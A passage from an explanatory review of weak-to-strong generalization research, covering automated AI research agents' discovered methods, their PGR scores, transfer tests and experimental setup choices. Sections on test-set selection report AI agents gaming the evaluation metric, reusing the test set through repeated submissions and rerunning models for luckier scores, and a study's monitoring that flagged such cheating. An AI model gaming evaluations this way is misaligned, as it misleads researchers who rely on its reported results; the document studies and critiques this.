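The two researchers had less freedom and feedback than the agents. They tuned four published methods, while the agents could start from the researchers' code, combine ideas freely and learn from each other's scores. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calls the study's benchmark "a bounded human comparison". The comparison shows that the agents found methods that scored higher than tuned versions of the old ones, but not what two researchers would have achieved with the same freedom and feedback.

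The task was also broader than the original experiment because Wen and colleagues allowed any method of bringing out the strong model's abilities, whether or not it relied on generalization from weak labels. A student that reached its ceiling mostly by making its own judgments more consistent would also get a PGR near 1. The 0.97 is therefore evidence that the strong model could nearly match its ceiling without correct labels on its training data, whereas Burns and colleagues' claim was about naive fine-tuning.

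A second team of nine agents worked without assigned directions. They quickly settled on similar ideas, such as self-training, and scored somewhat less than 0.69, almost three times the human baseline. Wen and colleagues conclude that different starting points make the search more efficient. But they compared only one team of each kind, and a later study did not find the same benefit. That study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), used a newer Claude model to look for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior in small language models. Thirty runs that started from a human researcher's idea did about as well as 30 in which Claude chose the direction, and giving five agents different human ideas did not help either. The agents in this study also began by reading a shared survey of earlier research, which may have made assigned directions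 less useful.

Wen and colleagues describe five of the methods that the agents discovered:

| Method | Chat PGR | Main idea | Students combined for the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolution strategy | 0.93 | Reward confident answers that stay the same when the two responses trade places | 16 |
| EM posterior | 0.78 | Estimate when the supervisor is wrong and correct its labels | 1 |
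| Overlap density | 0.75 | Keep the half of the weak labels that best fit the student's internal representations | 1 |
| MDL curriculum | 0.68 | Train on the supervisor's most confident labels first, then on all of them | 1 |
| Epiplexity | 0.62 | Soften the labels of examples from which the student learns little | 1 |

None of the five has the top score of 0.97, so the best-documented result is the 0.93.

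The MDL curriculum trains the student for two passes on the half of the examples with the most confident weak labels, then for three passes on all the examples at half the learning rate. This is similar to the baseline that uses only confident weak labels, yet its PGR is 0.68, while none of the researchers' four methods got above 0.23. The second phase may explain much of the gap. If it doesn't, either seven days of tuning left the older method well below its best score, or repeated testing inflated the new one. Running the baseline for the same five passes would help to distinguish these explanations.

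### Rewarding consistent answers

The method with a PGR of 0.93 begins with a probe on the strong model's activations, trained without labels using CCS. If one response is better than another, it should still be better when the two appear in the opposite order, so CCS trains the probe to give confident answers that favor the same response in both orders.

For each of 16 seeds, the method works as follows:

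1. **Find a probe.** Train one CCS probe for each layer of the strong model and keep the one with the lowest loss.
2. **Decide which side means "better".** The probe divides the examples into two groups but cannot tell which group is which. The method chooses the reading that agrees with the majority of the weak labels.
3. **Weight the examples.** When the probe and the supervisor agree, an example's weight is the higher of their two confidences. When they disagree, it is a small fraction of the lower one.
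4. **Train briefly.** Fine-tune the strong model on the supervisor's soft labels for one pass over a sample of the examples. Examples with a higher weight appear more often, and each appears with the responses in both orders.
5. **Search for better settings.** Make small random changes to the weights that LoRA added to the model. Shift the model toward the changes that make its answers more confident and consistent.

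In step 3, suppose the probe's confidence is 0.9, the supervisor's is 0.7, and the small fraction is one tenth. An example's weight is then 0.9 if the two agree and 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 if they disagree, so the student trains on an example where they agree about 13 times as often.

Step 5 is the evolution strategy. It scores the model on 200 random training examples, without their labels, using

fitness = average of [1 − |p₁ − (1 − p₂)|] · |2p₁ − 1|

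Here p₁ is the probability that the model prefers the response it sees first, and p₂ is the same probability after the two responses trade places. The first factor measures consistency and the second measures confidence. In each round, the method draws a random change δ, adds it to the weights to get a score F⁺, and subtracts it to get a score F⁻. It then updates the weights θ by

θ ← θ + α · (F⁺ − F⁻) / (2σ) · δ

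where σ is the typical size of the random changes and α sets the size of the step. If adding δ gives a better score than subtracting it, the weights move in the direction of δ.

The table shows the fitness of four possible answers to one question. In this invented example, response A is better and appears first in the original order.

| Student's behavior | p₁ | p₂ | Fitness | Final probability that A is better |
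|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers A in both orders | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.9 |
| Prefers B in both orders | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.1 |
| Prefers whichever comes first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| Is undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The score penalizes a student that favors whichever response comes first, but a consistently wrong student scores as well as a consistently right one. The method therefore depends on the weak labels, and on the model's existing ability to tell good responses from bad, to make the student prefer the better responses before the random search begins. If the supervisor were wrong on most of the examples, step 2 would choose the wrong interpretation of the probe.

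### The advantage of combining 16 students

Finally, the method combines the predictions of all 16 students. For each test question, every student judges the responses in both orders and averages the two results. The method then discards the highest and lowest 15% of the students' predictions (about two at each end) and averages the rest on the log-odds scale.

Combining models usually raises accuracy, because random mistakes that only a few of them make tend to cancel out. This effect isn't specific to weak supervision, so it would probably help the baselines too. Wen and colleagues show error bars for the baselines but do not report combining several students for any of them, or combining several models for the ceiling.

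Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 70%, and combining 16 models adds 2 percentage points to any method. These numbers are invented because the study reports PGR but not the accuracies behind it.

| Comparison | PGR |
|---|---|
| Naive fine-tuning, one student at 62.3% | 0.23 |
| Naive fine-tuning, 16 students combined at 64.3% | 0.43 |
| New method, one student at 67.3% | 0.73 |
| New method, 16 students combined at 69.3% | 0.93 |
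| New method and ceiling both combined, at 69.3% and 72% | 0.78 |

In this example, the new method is still far better than naive fine-tuning, but a like-for-like comparison reduces its lead from 0.70 to 0.50. The real effect could be larger or smaller. The method also gains a general advantage from judging every question in both orders, which the baselines may or may not have done.

The other four methods use a single student for their final answers, and their PGRs range from 0.62 to 0.78. Combining students is therefore unlikely to explain most of the improvement over 0.23.

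### Correcting the weak labels

The EM posterior method, which had a PGR of 0.78, treats each weak label as a noisy version of the correct answer. It estimates how reliable each label is, then combines the label with the strong model's own prediction.

1. **Ask the strong model.** Before any training, present each pair of responses with several prompts and in both orders. With three prompts, this gives six measurements of log p(A) − log p(B), the strong model's preference for response A over response B.
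2. **Describe each example.** Record the supervisor's confidence, the average of the strong model's preferences, how much they vary, and whether the two models agree.
3. **Estimate the supervisor's error rates.** Use these features to estimate how often the supervisor answers "A" when A is better, and how often it answers "A" when B is better.
4. **Calculate new labels.** Combine the error rates with the strong model's opinion by Bayes' rule, then adjust how confident the new labels are.
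5. **Train and repeat.** Fine-tune the student on the new labels, use its predictions to re-estimate the supervisor's error rates, and calculate the labels again. The method does this twice.

Expectation maximization (EM) is a standard technique that alternates between estimating unknown quantities (here, the correct answers) and fitting a model to those estimates. Step 3 has no correct answers to learn from, so it uses the error rates that make the observed weak labels most probable, given the strong model's predictions.

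Bayes' rule in step 4 can be written with odds:

odds that A is better = (strong model's odds for A) × P(weak label | A is better) / P(weak label | B is better)

Suppose the supervisor answers "B". In the middle column of the table, it is fairly reliable on this kind of example, answering "B" 60% of the time when B is better and 20% when A is better. In the last column, those rates are 50% and 45%, so its answer is barely informative.

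| Strong model's probability for A | New probability for A, fairly reliable supervisor | New probability for A, barely informative supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

The strong model needs a probability above 0.75 to overturn the more reliable supervisor's label, but with the less reliable supervisor, the new label stays close to the strong model's original prediction.

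Unlike the confidence loss, the EM method adjusts the balance between the weak label and the student's own prediction for each example. It also starts from the strong model's predictions before it is trained on the weak labels, when it has not yet learned the supervisor's mistakes. The method therefore needs those initial predictions to be useful. If the strong model's probabilities are all near 0.5, the method has no basis for correcting the weak labels.

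### Choosing the best of many noisy runs

The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned their test set into a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. In an extreme case, one agent trained students with many seeds, used the best-scoring one to train the next generation, and repeated the process. Anthropic reports detecting and disqualifying entries that gamed the metric in other ways.

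The highest score among many tries is too high on average, even without misconduct or mistakes. Suppose a method has a true PGR of 0.23, and each run's measured PGR differs from this by a random amount. The table gives the expected best score for three noise levels, assuming independent runs and normally distributed errors.

| Number of runs | Standard deviation 0.05 | Standard deviation 0.10 | Standard deviation 0.25 |
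|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| 1,000 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 1.04 |

Selection can easily double a score of 0.23, but reaching 0.97 with no real improvement would take very large noise and hundreds of tries. The GPT-2 rerun on SciQ did have noise that large, but its gap between supervisor and ceiling was less than 5 points, whereas Wen and colleagues chose their pair for its wide gap. Luck alone therefore probably doesn't explain the whole rise, though it could explain a noticeable part of it.

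Whether a lucky score holds up later depends on the kind of luck. A seed can produce a student that really is more accurate, or one that happens to do well on these particular test questions. Suppose real differences between students have a standard deviation of 0.06 in PGR and luck with test questions has a standard deviation of 0.08, for a combined standard deviation of 0.10. Real differences then account for 36% of the variation (0.06² / 0.10²) and, on average, 36% of the winner's lead.

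| How the best of 100 students is tested | Expected PGR |
|---|---|
| On the questions used to select it | 0.48 |
| On new questions | 0.32 |
| New questions, after retraining with a new seed | 0.23 |

Testing the selected student on new questions removes the effect of luck on the original questions, but the student keeps its real advantage over others trained with the same method. A replication therefore needs new seeds as well as new data, because only retraining shows what someone else would get from the method.

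Repeating the selection over several generations makes the problem worse. Each generation learns from a student that the agent chose for its test score, so information about the test answers gradually gets into the training. Combining 16 seeds, as the CCS method does, makes the result depend less on any one seed, but an agent can still try several groups of 16 or several settings and submit the best.

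Wen and colleagues also tracked how complex the agents' methods were. Complexity rose with PGR at first, then hardly changed as PGR kept rising. They take this as a sign that the agents were not simply adding more tricks. The same pattern would also appear if some of the later progress came from tuning the methods to the test set or from lucky runs.

The team found that limiting the number of submissions suppressed this behavior only when the limit was very strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours. At more practical limits, the agents used their submissions more carefully but still behaved the same way.

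The later study by Chen and colleagues changed the evaluation instead. Agents submitted trained models and never saw the test examples. The researchers kept one benchmark hidden during the search and used it to choose among the leading methods. They then tested the chosen method with a behavioral audit that they had not used for any selection. Another version of that paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), describes the best of roughly 150 scores as "biased upwards by taking a maximum over noisy evaluations". Its monitoring flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, and 26 of the 39 involved rerunning the same model to get a luckier score. Only one flagged method reached the top three in its search.

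Wen and colleagues do not report how much seed selection contributed to the 0.97, or what the winning method scores on average when retrained with new seeds. That average would be the fairest number to compare with 0.23.

### Transfer to math and code

The team's best evidence against pure luck is a transfer test. They took two methods that the agents had found on chat data and applied them to math and code. They could adjust the settings, such as the learning rate, but could not add or remove parts of a method. Anthropic gives these results:

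| Method | Math PGR | Code PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Most effective method on chat | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | 0.75 | Below 0 |

The first method transferred to both tasks. Its PGR of 0.47 on code is half its chat score, but still twice the best hand-tuned method's PGR. If the agent had only found a lucky seed for the chat questions, the method would not have had an advantage on math, so at least part of its improvement is real.

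The second method worked on math but made the student worse than its supervisor on code. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the method's heavy reliance on the strong model's zero-shot answers, which are much less accurate on code than on math. They do not name the method, but their description fits the EM posterior, which uses the untrained model's predictions to correct the labels. A user without correct answers to check against might not notice such a failure, because the same procedure had worked on two other tasks.

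The team reports transfer results for only two methods, and adjusting the settings on each new task allows some further selection. All three tasks used the same two Qwen models, so the results don't show whether the methods would work on another pair. A procedure that suits the internal activations of Qwen3-4B-Base might not suit those of a different model.

On math and code, Wen and colleagues found that methods exploiting patterns in the dataset also did well on the harder, less familiar test sets, so good scores there do not rule out shortcuts. They recommend searching across several domains and then testing the resulting methods on entirely new datasets.

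### The test on Claude Sonnet 4

Anthropic also tried one discovered method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's own training system and a dataset about which chat responses are more helpful. The best version improved the score on held-out data by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

Accounts of this test differ on which method it used. Anthropic's announcement says it was the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* also reports that the winning method brought no significant improvement. But the technical post by Wen and colleagues identifies the method as the EM posterior, which had a chat PGR of 0.78. The test therefore did not include the method with a PGR of 0.97, and its result does not show whether that method would work on Sonnet 4. Neither Anthropic nor Wen and colleagues report any test of that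 method on a model larger than Qwen3-4B-Base.

Wen and colleagues trace the result to the first step of the EM method. They asked the model to choose between responses A and B with a single token, and its preferences on the production data were too weak to correct many labels. In the earlier example with a fairly reliable supervisor, a strong model that gives A a probability of 0.52 leaves the supervisor's "B" in place. If most probabilities are this close to 0.5, the new labels are nearly the same as the old ones, and the student learns nearly the same thing from them.

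The researchers suspect they failed to elicit the model's knowledge. They suggest letting it reason before it chooses, or comparing the probabilities it gives to longer pieces of text, but they had tried neither. Their explanation is plausible, because the second method in the transfer test failed on code for a similar reason, but it is untested. The result can't be converted into a PGR because the researchers give no supervisor or ceiling scores for it. It is weak evidence about the EM method on large models and no evidence about the other discovered methods.

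A search that uses only small models can miss the methods that would suit a large model best. Wen and colleagues note that ideas involving reinforcement learning or examples in the prompt mostly failed in their search because the small models were not capable enough, and that these ideas might work on larger ones.

### The released code and data

Anthropic released the code, the datasets and the agents' starting directions in a repository called automated-w2s-research. According to SourcePulse's summary of the documentation, the repository has an MIT license and includes the chat, math and code data, the baseline methods, the program that runs the agents, and a server that calculates PGR. Users can run a baseline with a single command, without the agents.

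The repository also contains a version of unsupervised elicitation that gives the model worked examples. The researchers left it out of their main experiments because Qwen3-4B-Base was not good at learning from examples in a prompt. An automated summary, *Sandbox for Automated Weak-to-Strong AI Alignment Research*, states that training uses LoRA and that the download includes stored results for the baselines. These stored results let new experiments start from the same supervisor predictions.

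Users who want to repeat the search can run each agent as an ordinary process on their own computer, or in an isolated container on either that computer or rented cloud machines. The first option is the simplest and is convenient for finding bugs, but the resulting scores are not trustworthy because the agent may be able to read the correct answers.

No outside group appears to have published a rerun of the baselines, the search or the discovered methods by early December 2026. Kirgis and colleagues cite the study's result in a survey of AI agents doing AI research, but do not repeat it. Checking the 0.93 result would not require another $18,000 search. Each fine-tuning run takes less than two hours, so initially training 16 new students would take less than 32 hours on one machine, plus the time for the evolution strategy. Training 16 students with naive fine-tuning on the same data would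 take about as long and would show how much of the difference comes from combining students.

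## Setup choices that change the measured gain

The weak-to-strong design leaves many details open, such as how long to train, how many weak labels to use and how to score the result. So researchers who follow the same three steps can measure different gains with the same two models. Even within the 2023 paper, Burns and colleagues trained their students differently in each setting.

| Setting | Passes over the data | Early stopping | Batch size | Weak labels |
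|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text datasets | At most 2 | Based on weak labels | 32 | Soft |
| Chess puzzles | 5 | None | 32 | Hard (the supervisor's top move) |
| Reward modeling | 1 | None | 220 | Soft |

PGR also differed widely between the three settings. The settings differ in training length, stopping rule and label type as well as task, so these results don't isolate the effect of the task.

### Training length and stopping

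Overfitting usually means that a model memorizes its training examples, which tends to take several passes over the data. A student can also overfit to its supervisor by learning the pattern of the supervisor's mistakes and making the same kinds of mistakes on new questions.

Burns and colleagues looked for this effect by checking reward models against correct answers throughout training. The student's accuracy typically rose until the end when the gap between supervisor and student was small, but when the gap was large, it often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first pass through the data. No example had repeated by then, so memorization can't explain the decline.

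The measured gain depended considerably on when training stopped. On the text datasets, the student checkpoint that was most accurate against the correct answers had a PGR about 15 points higher than the final checkpoint. Choosing the checkpoint by its agreement with the weak labels gave only about a third of that improvement, because agreement also rises when the student copies its supervisor's errors. In reward modeling, the best checkpoint's PGR was about 5 points higher than the final one's.

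Choosing the best version by its test score can also inflate the measured gain, because the highest score may be partly luck. Burns and colleagues note that their best scores may be slightly too high for this reason. If ten equally good versions had independent errors of 1 percentage point and the gap between supervisor and ceiling were 28 points, luck alone would add about 5 points of PGR. The real effect is probably smaller, because the versions' errors are not independent.

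The choice of when to stop training also affects comparisons between methods. Ideal stopping helped much less with the confidence loss than with naive fine-tuning, so some of the confidence loss's advantage may come from making the student less sensitive to a poor stopping rule.

Shorter training isn't always better, as the results for small-gap reward models show. In experiments by Oh and colleagues, training past the early gain often lowered the student's accuracy to the supervisor's level or below. But their theoretical analysis shows that with finite data, a student can beat its supervisor without early stopping.

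### The number of weak labels

Training a student on more weak labels can make it worse, even though more correct labels usually improve a model, because the student also learns more of the supervisor's errors.

Some of the clearest measurements come from distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher). *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) trained language models from scratch on other models' next-token predictions, using between 8 billion and 512 billion tokens of text. A student larger than its teacher could predict text better than the teacher after a moderate amount of training, but with more training text its error rose again until it matched the teacher's.

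Busbridge and colleagues explain why a larger student eventually matches its teacher, but not why it can outperform the teacher before then. The student can represent everything the teacher does, and once it has seen the teacher's outputs on enough of the possible inputs, it matches the teacher on all of them. Their token counts can't be converted into a recommended number of weak labels, because their students were trained from scratch to predict text rather than to answer yes-or-no questions.

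Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, offer an explanation for the gain itself. In their first model, the teacher and student are linear regressions of the same size. The teacher learns from correct labels with added noise, and the student learns only from the teacher's predictions on new inputs. Neither uses early stopping.

Each new input shows the student what the teacher's weights do in one direction. If there are at least as many inputs as weights, the student recovers the teacher exactly and gains nothing. With fewer inputs, it loses some of the teacher's knowledge and some of its error. On average, it keeps more of both in directions where the inputs vary a lot. The student can improve on the teacher if most of what it loses is error.

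A simplified version of the calculation shows the trade-off. If the student keeps a share r of the teacher's weight in some direction, its squared error from that direction is roughly

v · [(1 − r)² · b² + r² · s²]

where v is the variance of the inputs in that direction, b is the correct weight and s² is the average squared error in the teacher's weight. The first term is lost knowledge and the second is inherited error. The table adds up two directions with invented values: a strong one (v = 1, b = 1, s² = 0.1) and a weak one (v = 0.1, b = 1, s² = 4). It ignores the extra variation that comes from which inputs the student happens to see.

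| Number of weak labels | Share kept, strong direction | Share kept, weak direction | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Moderate | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Enough to copy the teacher | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

The useful range depends on the data. Zeinalpour and Najafi simulated models with 400 weights and a teacher trained on 200 examples. They varied the noise in the teacher's labels and how steeply the variance of the inputs falls from one direction to the next.

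| Fall in variance | Noise in the teacher's labels | Number of weak labels with which the student beat the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Slower | Low | About 18 or more |
| Slower | High | Any number tested |
| Faster | Low | About 39 or more |
| Faster | High | 1 or 2, or about 30 or more |

In all four cases the gain disappears at 400 labels, when the student becomes a copy.

More labels don't always bring the student closer to copying the teacher. In a second model, the teacher and student each use a limited number of random features of the inputs, and the student can gain only if it has more features than the teacher. If the number of labels is the tighter limit on the student, a gain appears only within a certain range of label counts, or not at all. If the number of features is the tighter limit and is large enough, the gain appears above a threshold number of labels, and adding more doesn't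 remove it.

Neither paper fine-tunes a pretrained language model on different numbers of weak labels. The 2023 reward modeling curves come closer to this comparison. During a single pass, each training step uses new labels, so a decline before the end means that the student did better after fewer labels. But later steps also add weight updates, and the effects of labels and updates can't be separated from these curves. A cleaner test would train separate students on, for example, 500, 5,000 and 50,000 weak labels, once with the same number of passes and once with the same number of updates. Label counts in existing experiments already differ by more than a factor of ten, from 4,000 in the reverse KL study to 50,000 for the original chess students.

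### Examples with easy and hard patterns

The type of example matters as well as the number. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, argue that the most useful examples contain both an easy pattern, which the supervisor can recognize, and a hard pattern, which only the student can.

Suppose a supervisor recognizes negative film reviews by words like "boring" but misses sarcasm. It will correctly label a sarcastic review that also contains "boring". From many such reviews, the student can learn that this kind of sarcasm indicates a negative review, and then recognize sarcastic reviews with no obviously negative words. It can't learn this from the purely sarcastic reviews, because the supervisor's labels for them are too unreliable.

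Datasets don't come with these patterns marked, so Shin and colleagues estimate which examples contain both:

1. **Find the examples with only a hard pattern.** These are the examples on which the supervisor has low confidence.
2. **Find the overlap.** Each remaining example gets a score for its similarity to the hard examples, which is the largest absolute inner product between its internal representation and any of theirs. Examples with high scores count as containing both patterns, and the rest as containing only an easy one.

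In an idealized case with one number for each pattern, a hard example is (0, 1), an easy one is (1, 0) and an overlapping one is (1, 1). The inner product with the hard example is 0 for the easy one and 1 for the overlapping one. Real scores are less distinct, so the method finds the point where they shift and puts the threshold there. It sets the confidence threshold the same way.

Shin and colleagues tested the effect of overlapping examples on 19 text datasets, using the two models from EleutherAI's replication and training linear probes on the student. For each dataset, they kept the number of training examples fixed and varied the share of overlapping examples from 0% to 100%. The student's accuracy generally rose with that share. With enough overlap, the student approached its ceiling on some datasets, while on others it did about as well as its supervisor or worse.

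Raising the overlap share in this test also leaves fewer of the labels that are most likely to be wrong, because examples with low supervisor confidence never count as overlapping. Filtering by confidence alone might therefore produce part of the gain. In simulations with known patterns, adding examples with only easy or only hard patterns did not help, which supports the overlap explanation. A stronger test on real text would compare overlapping and easy examples whose labels are equally accurate.

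The estimated overlap ranges from 13% of the student's training examples in PAWS, a dataset of paraphrases, to 77% in Amazon reviews. But the main experiment varies overlap within each dataset, so it doesn't measure how much of the difference in PGR between datasets comes from overlap. A rough comparison suggests other factors matter a lot. The table combines the overlap estimates with PGRs calculated from the Tongyi team's naive fine-tuning results for Qwen-14B.

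| Dataset | Estimated overlap | PGR, GPT-2 as supervisor | PGR, Qwen-1.8B as supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 46% | 46% | 45% |
| CosmosQA | 48% | 21% | 22% |
| BoolQ | 50% | 4% | 18% |

The three datasets have almost the same estimated overlap but very different values of performance gap recovered (PGR). The comparison is imperfect because the two teams used different models and each PGR comes from a single reported run. However, Shin and colleagues found in a separate test with smaller models that overlapping examples detected with one type of model were also useful for training another.

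Overlap may be more useful for choosing data than for predicting PGR. The researchers created two pools of examples, one with 90% estimated overlap and one with 10%. In each of 25 rounds, their algorithm estimated each pool's overlap, added an allowance for uncertainty so that it would keep trying both, and drew examples from the pool with the higher total. On Amazon reviews and DREAM, a dataset of questions about dialogues, students trained on these examples did better on average over 20 seeds than students trained on random draws. The researchers do not expect the same result on every dataset.

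### How much pretraining the student needs

A student can only recognize hard patterns if pretraining has given it suitable internal features. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested students saved at different stages of pretraining, using the open models Pythia-6.9B (154 checkpoints) and OLMo-7B (317). One-billion-parameter versions of these models labeled 4,000 pairs of chatbot responses for harmlessness or helpfulness. The researchers then trained only a linear output layer on each student, for one pass over these labels, and averaged the results over five seeds.

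The earliest checkpoints failed to beat the supervisor. Later ones overtook it, and then their accuracy leveled off and fluctuated. For Pythia, roughly the first 15 checkpoints failed to beat the supervisor. Pythia's early checkpoints are close together, so the 15th comes at step 4,000 of 143,000, less than 3% of the way through pretraining. Insufficient pretraining is therefore unlikely to explain low gains in replications that used finished models of this size, at least on similar tasks.

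Yao and colleagues also looked for a way to predict a student's success. At each of the first 50 checkpoints, they trained a linear probe on correct labels and compared its accuracy with that of the student trained on weak labels. The table shows the share of the variation in student accuracy (R²) that the probe and the model's ordinary evaluation loss each account for.

| Student and task | Linear probe | Evaluation loss |
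|---|---|---|
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |

The probe was the better predictor in three of the four cases. This is partly expected, because the student is also a linear classifier on a frozen model and differs mainly in being trained on weak labels instead of correct ones. The probe therefore comes close to measuring the strong ceiling, and the correlation mostly shows that students do better when the task is easier to learn from their features. A probe also needs correct labels, which limits its use in the real problem.

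The paper calls pretraining "the essential prerequisite" for weak-to-strong generalization. It proves that, for one kind of difficult task, a student starting from random weights fails to learn even from correct labels. Zeinalpour and Najafi's linear students can beat their teachers without pretraining, so the claim doesn't hold for every model and task. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that gains are possible without pretraining in some settings and limit their practical claim to large language models.

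### Scoring, label type and LoRA

The main replications also differ in their metric (accuracy or AUC), their type of weak label (soft or hard) and how much of the student they train (full fine-tuning or LoRA). Each of these choices could plausibly change PGR, but none of the replications isolates the effect of any of them.

**Accuracy and AUC** can give different PGRs for the same models, even when every model uses the best possible cutoff between "yes" and "no". The table uses the earlier example of a supervisor at 60%, a student at 75% and a ceiling at 90%, assuming that each model's scores for "yes" and "no" examples follow two bell curves of equal width.

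| Metric | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, best cutoffs | 60% | 75% | 90% | 0.50 |
| AUC | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| Accuracy, poor cutoff for the student | 60% | 70% | 90% | 0.33 |

The poor cutoff lowers PGR by 17 points when the metric is accuracy and has no effect on AUC.

**Soft and hard labels.** Suppose the correct answer is "yes", and the supervisor gives it a probability of 0.45 while the student gives it 0.60. A soft label keeps the 0.45, so training pushes the student toward "no" with a strength of 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15. A hard label rounds the 0.45 down to "no", which quadruples the push to 0.60. Hard labels also strengthen the push toward correct answers that the supervisor is unsure of, so they could help or hurt overall.

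The form of the weak labels can also affect the student's confidence. Busbridge and colleagues found that students trained on the teacher's full probabilities had confidence that matched their accuracy well, while students trained only on the teacher's top choice were overconfident. Their experiment used small students learning to predict text, but overconfidence could matter for any method that uses the student's confidence to decide which weak labels to trust.

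**LoRA and full fine-tuning.** LoRA limits how far training can change the student, which might prevent the student from learning its supervisor's errors or from learning the task. In Zeinalpour and Najafi's second model, a limit on the student can produce either result, but that model does not represent LoRA. Shin and colleagues justify their linear probes by citing the 2023 paper's finding that probes often give similar results to full fine-tuning. This finding is somewhat reassuring about training only part of a model, but it does not come from a test of LoRA.

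Burns and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting on seven of the text datasets. For prompting, they put five examples with weak labels into the student's prompt instead of training on them. With the largest students, prompting did about as well as naive fine-tuning or better, but fine-tuning with the confidence loss beat both. A replication with large students could therefore include prompting as a baseline that needs no training.

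### What to report

Other researchers can rerun a weak-to-strong experiment and compare its results with earlier ones if the report states:

- **Models:** the exact checkpoint of the supervisor and the student, and whether each is a base model or a chat model.
- **Data:** how the researchers converted and split each dataset, and the number of examples in each part. Questions that share a passage or premise should stay in the same part, as in the original text experiments.
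- **Weak labels:** how many there are, whether they are soft or hard, and how accurate they are on the student's training examples.
- **Training:** the loss and its settings, the learning rate, the batch size, the number of passes and which weights change.
- **Stopping:** the rule, the labels it uses, and the student's score at the end of training as well as at the chosen point.
- **Use of correct answers:** every decision that relied on them, including the choice of settings.
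- **Scores:** the results for the supervisor, student, ceiling and untrained student, with the prompt for the untrained student. PGR alone is not enough.
- **Uncertainty:** the number of test questions, the number of seeds and the result for each seed.
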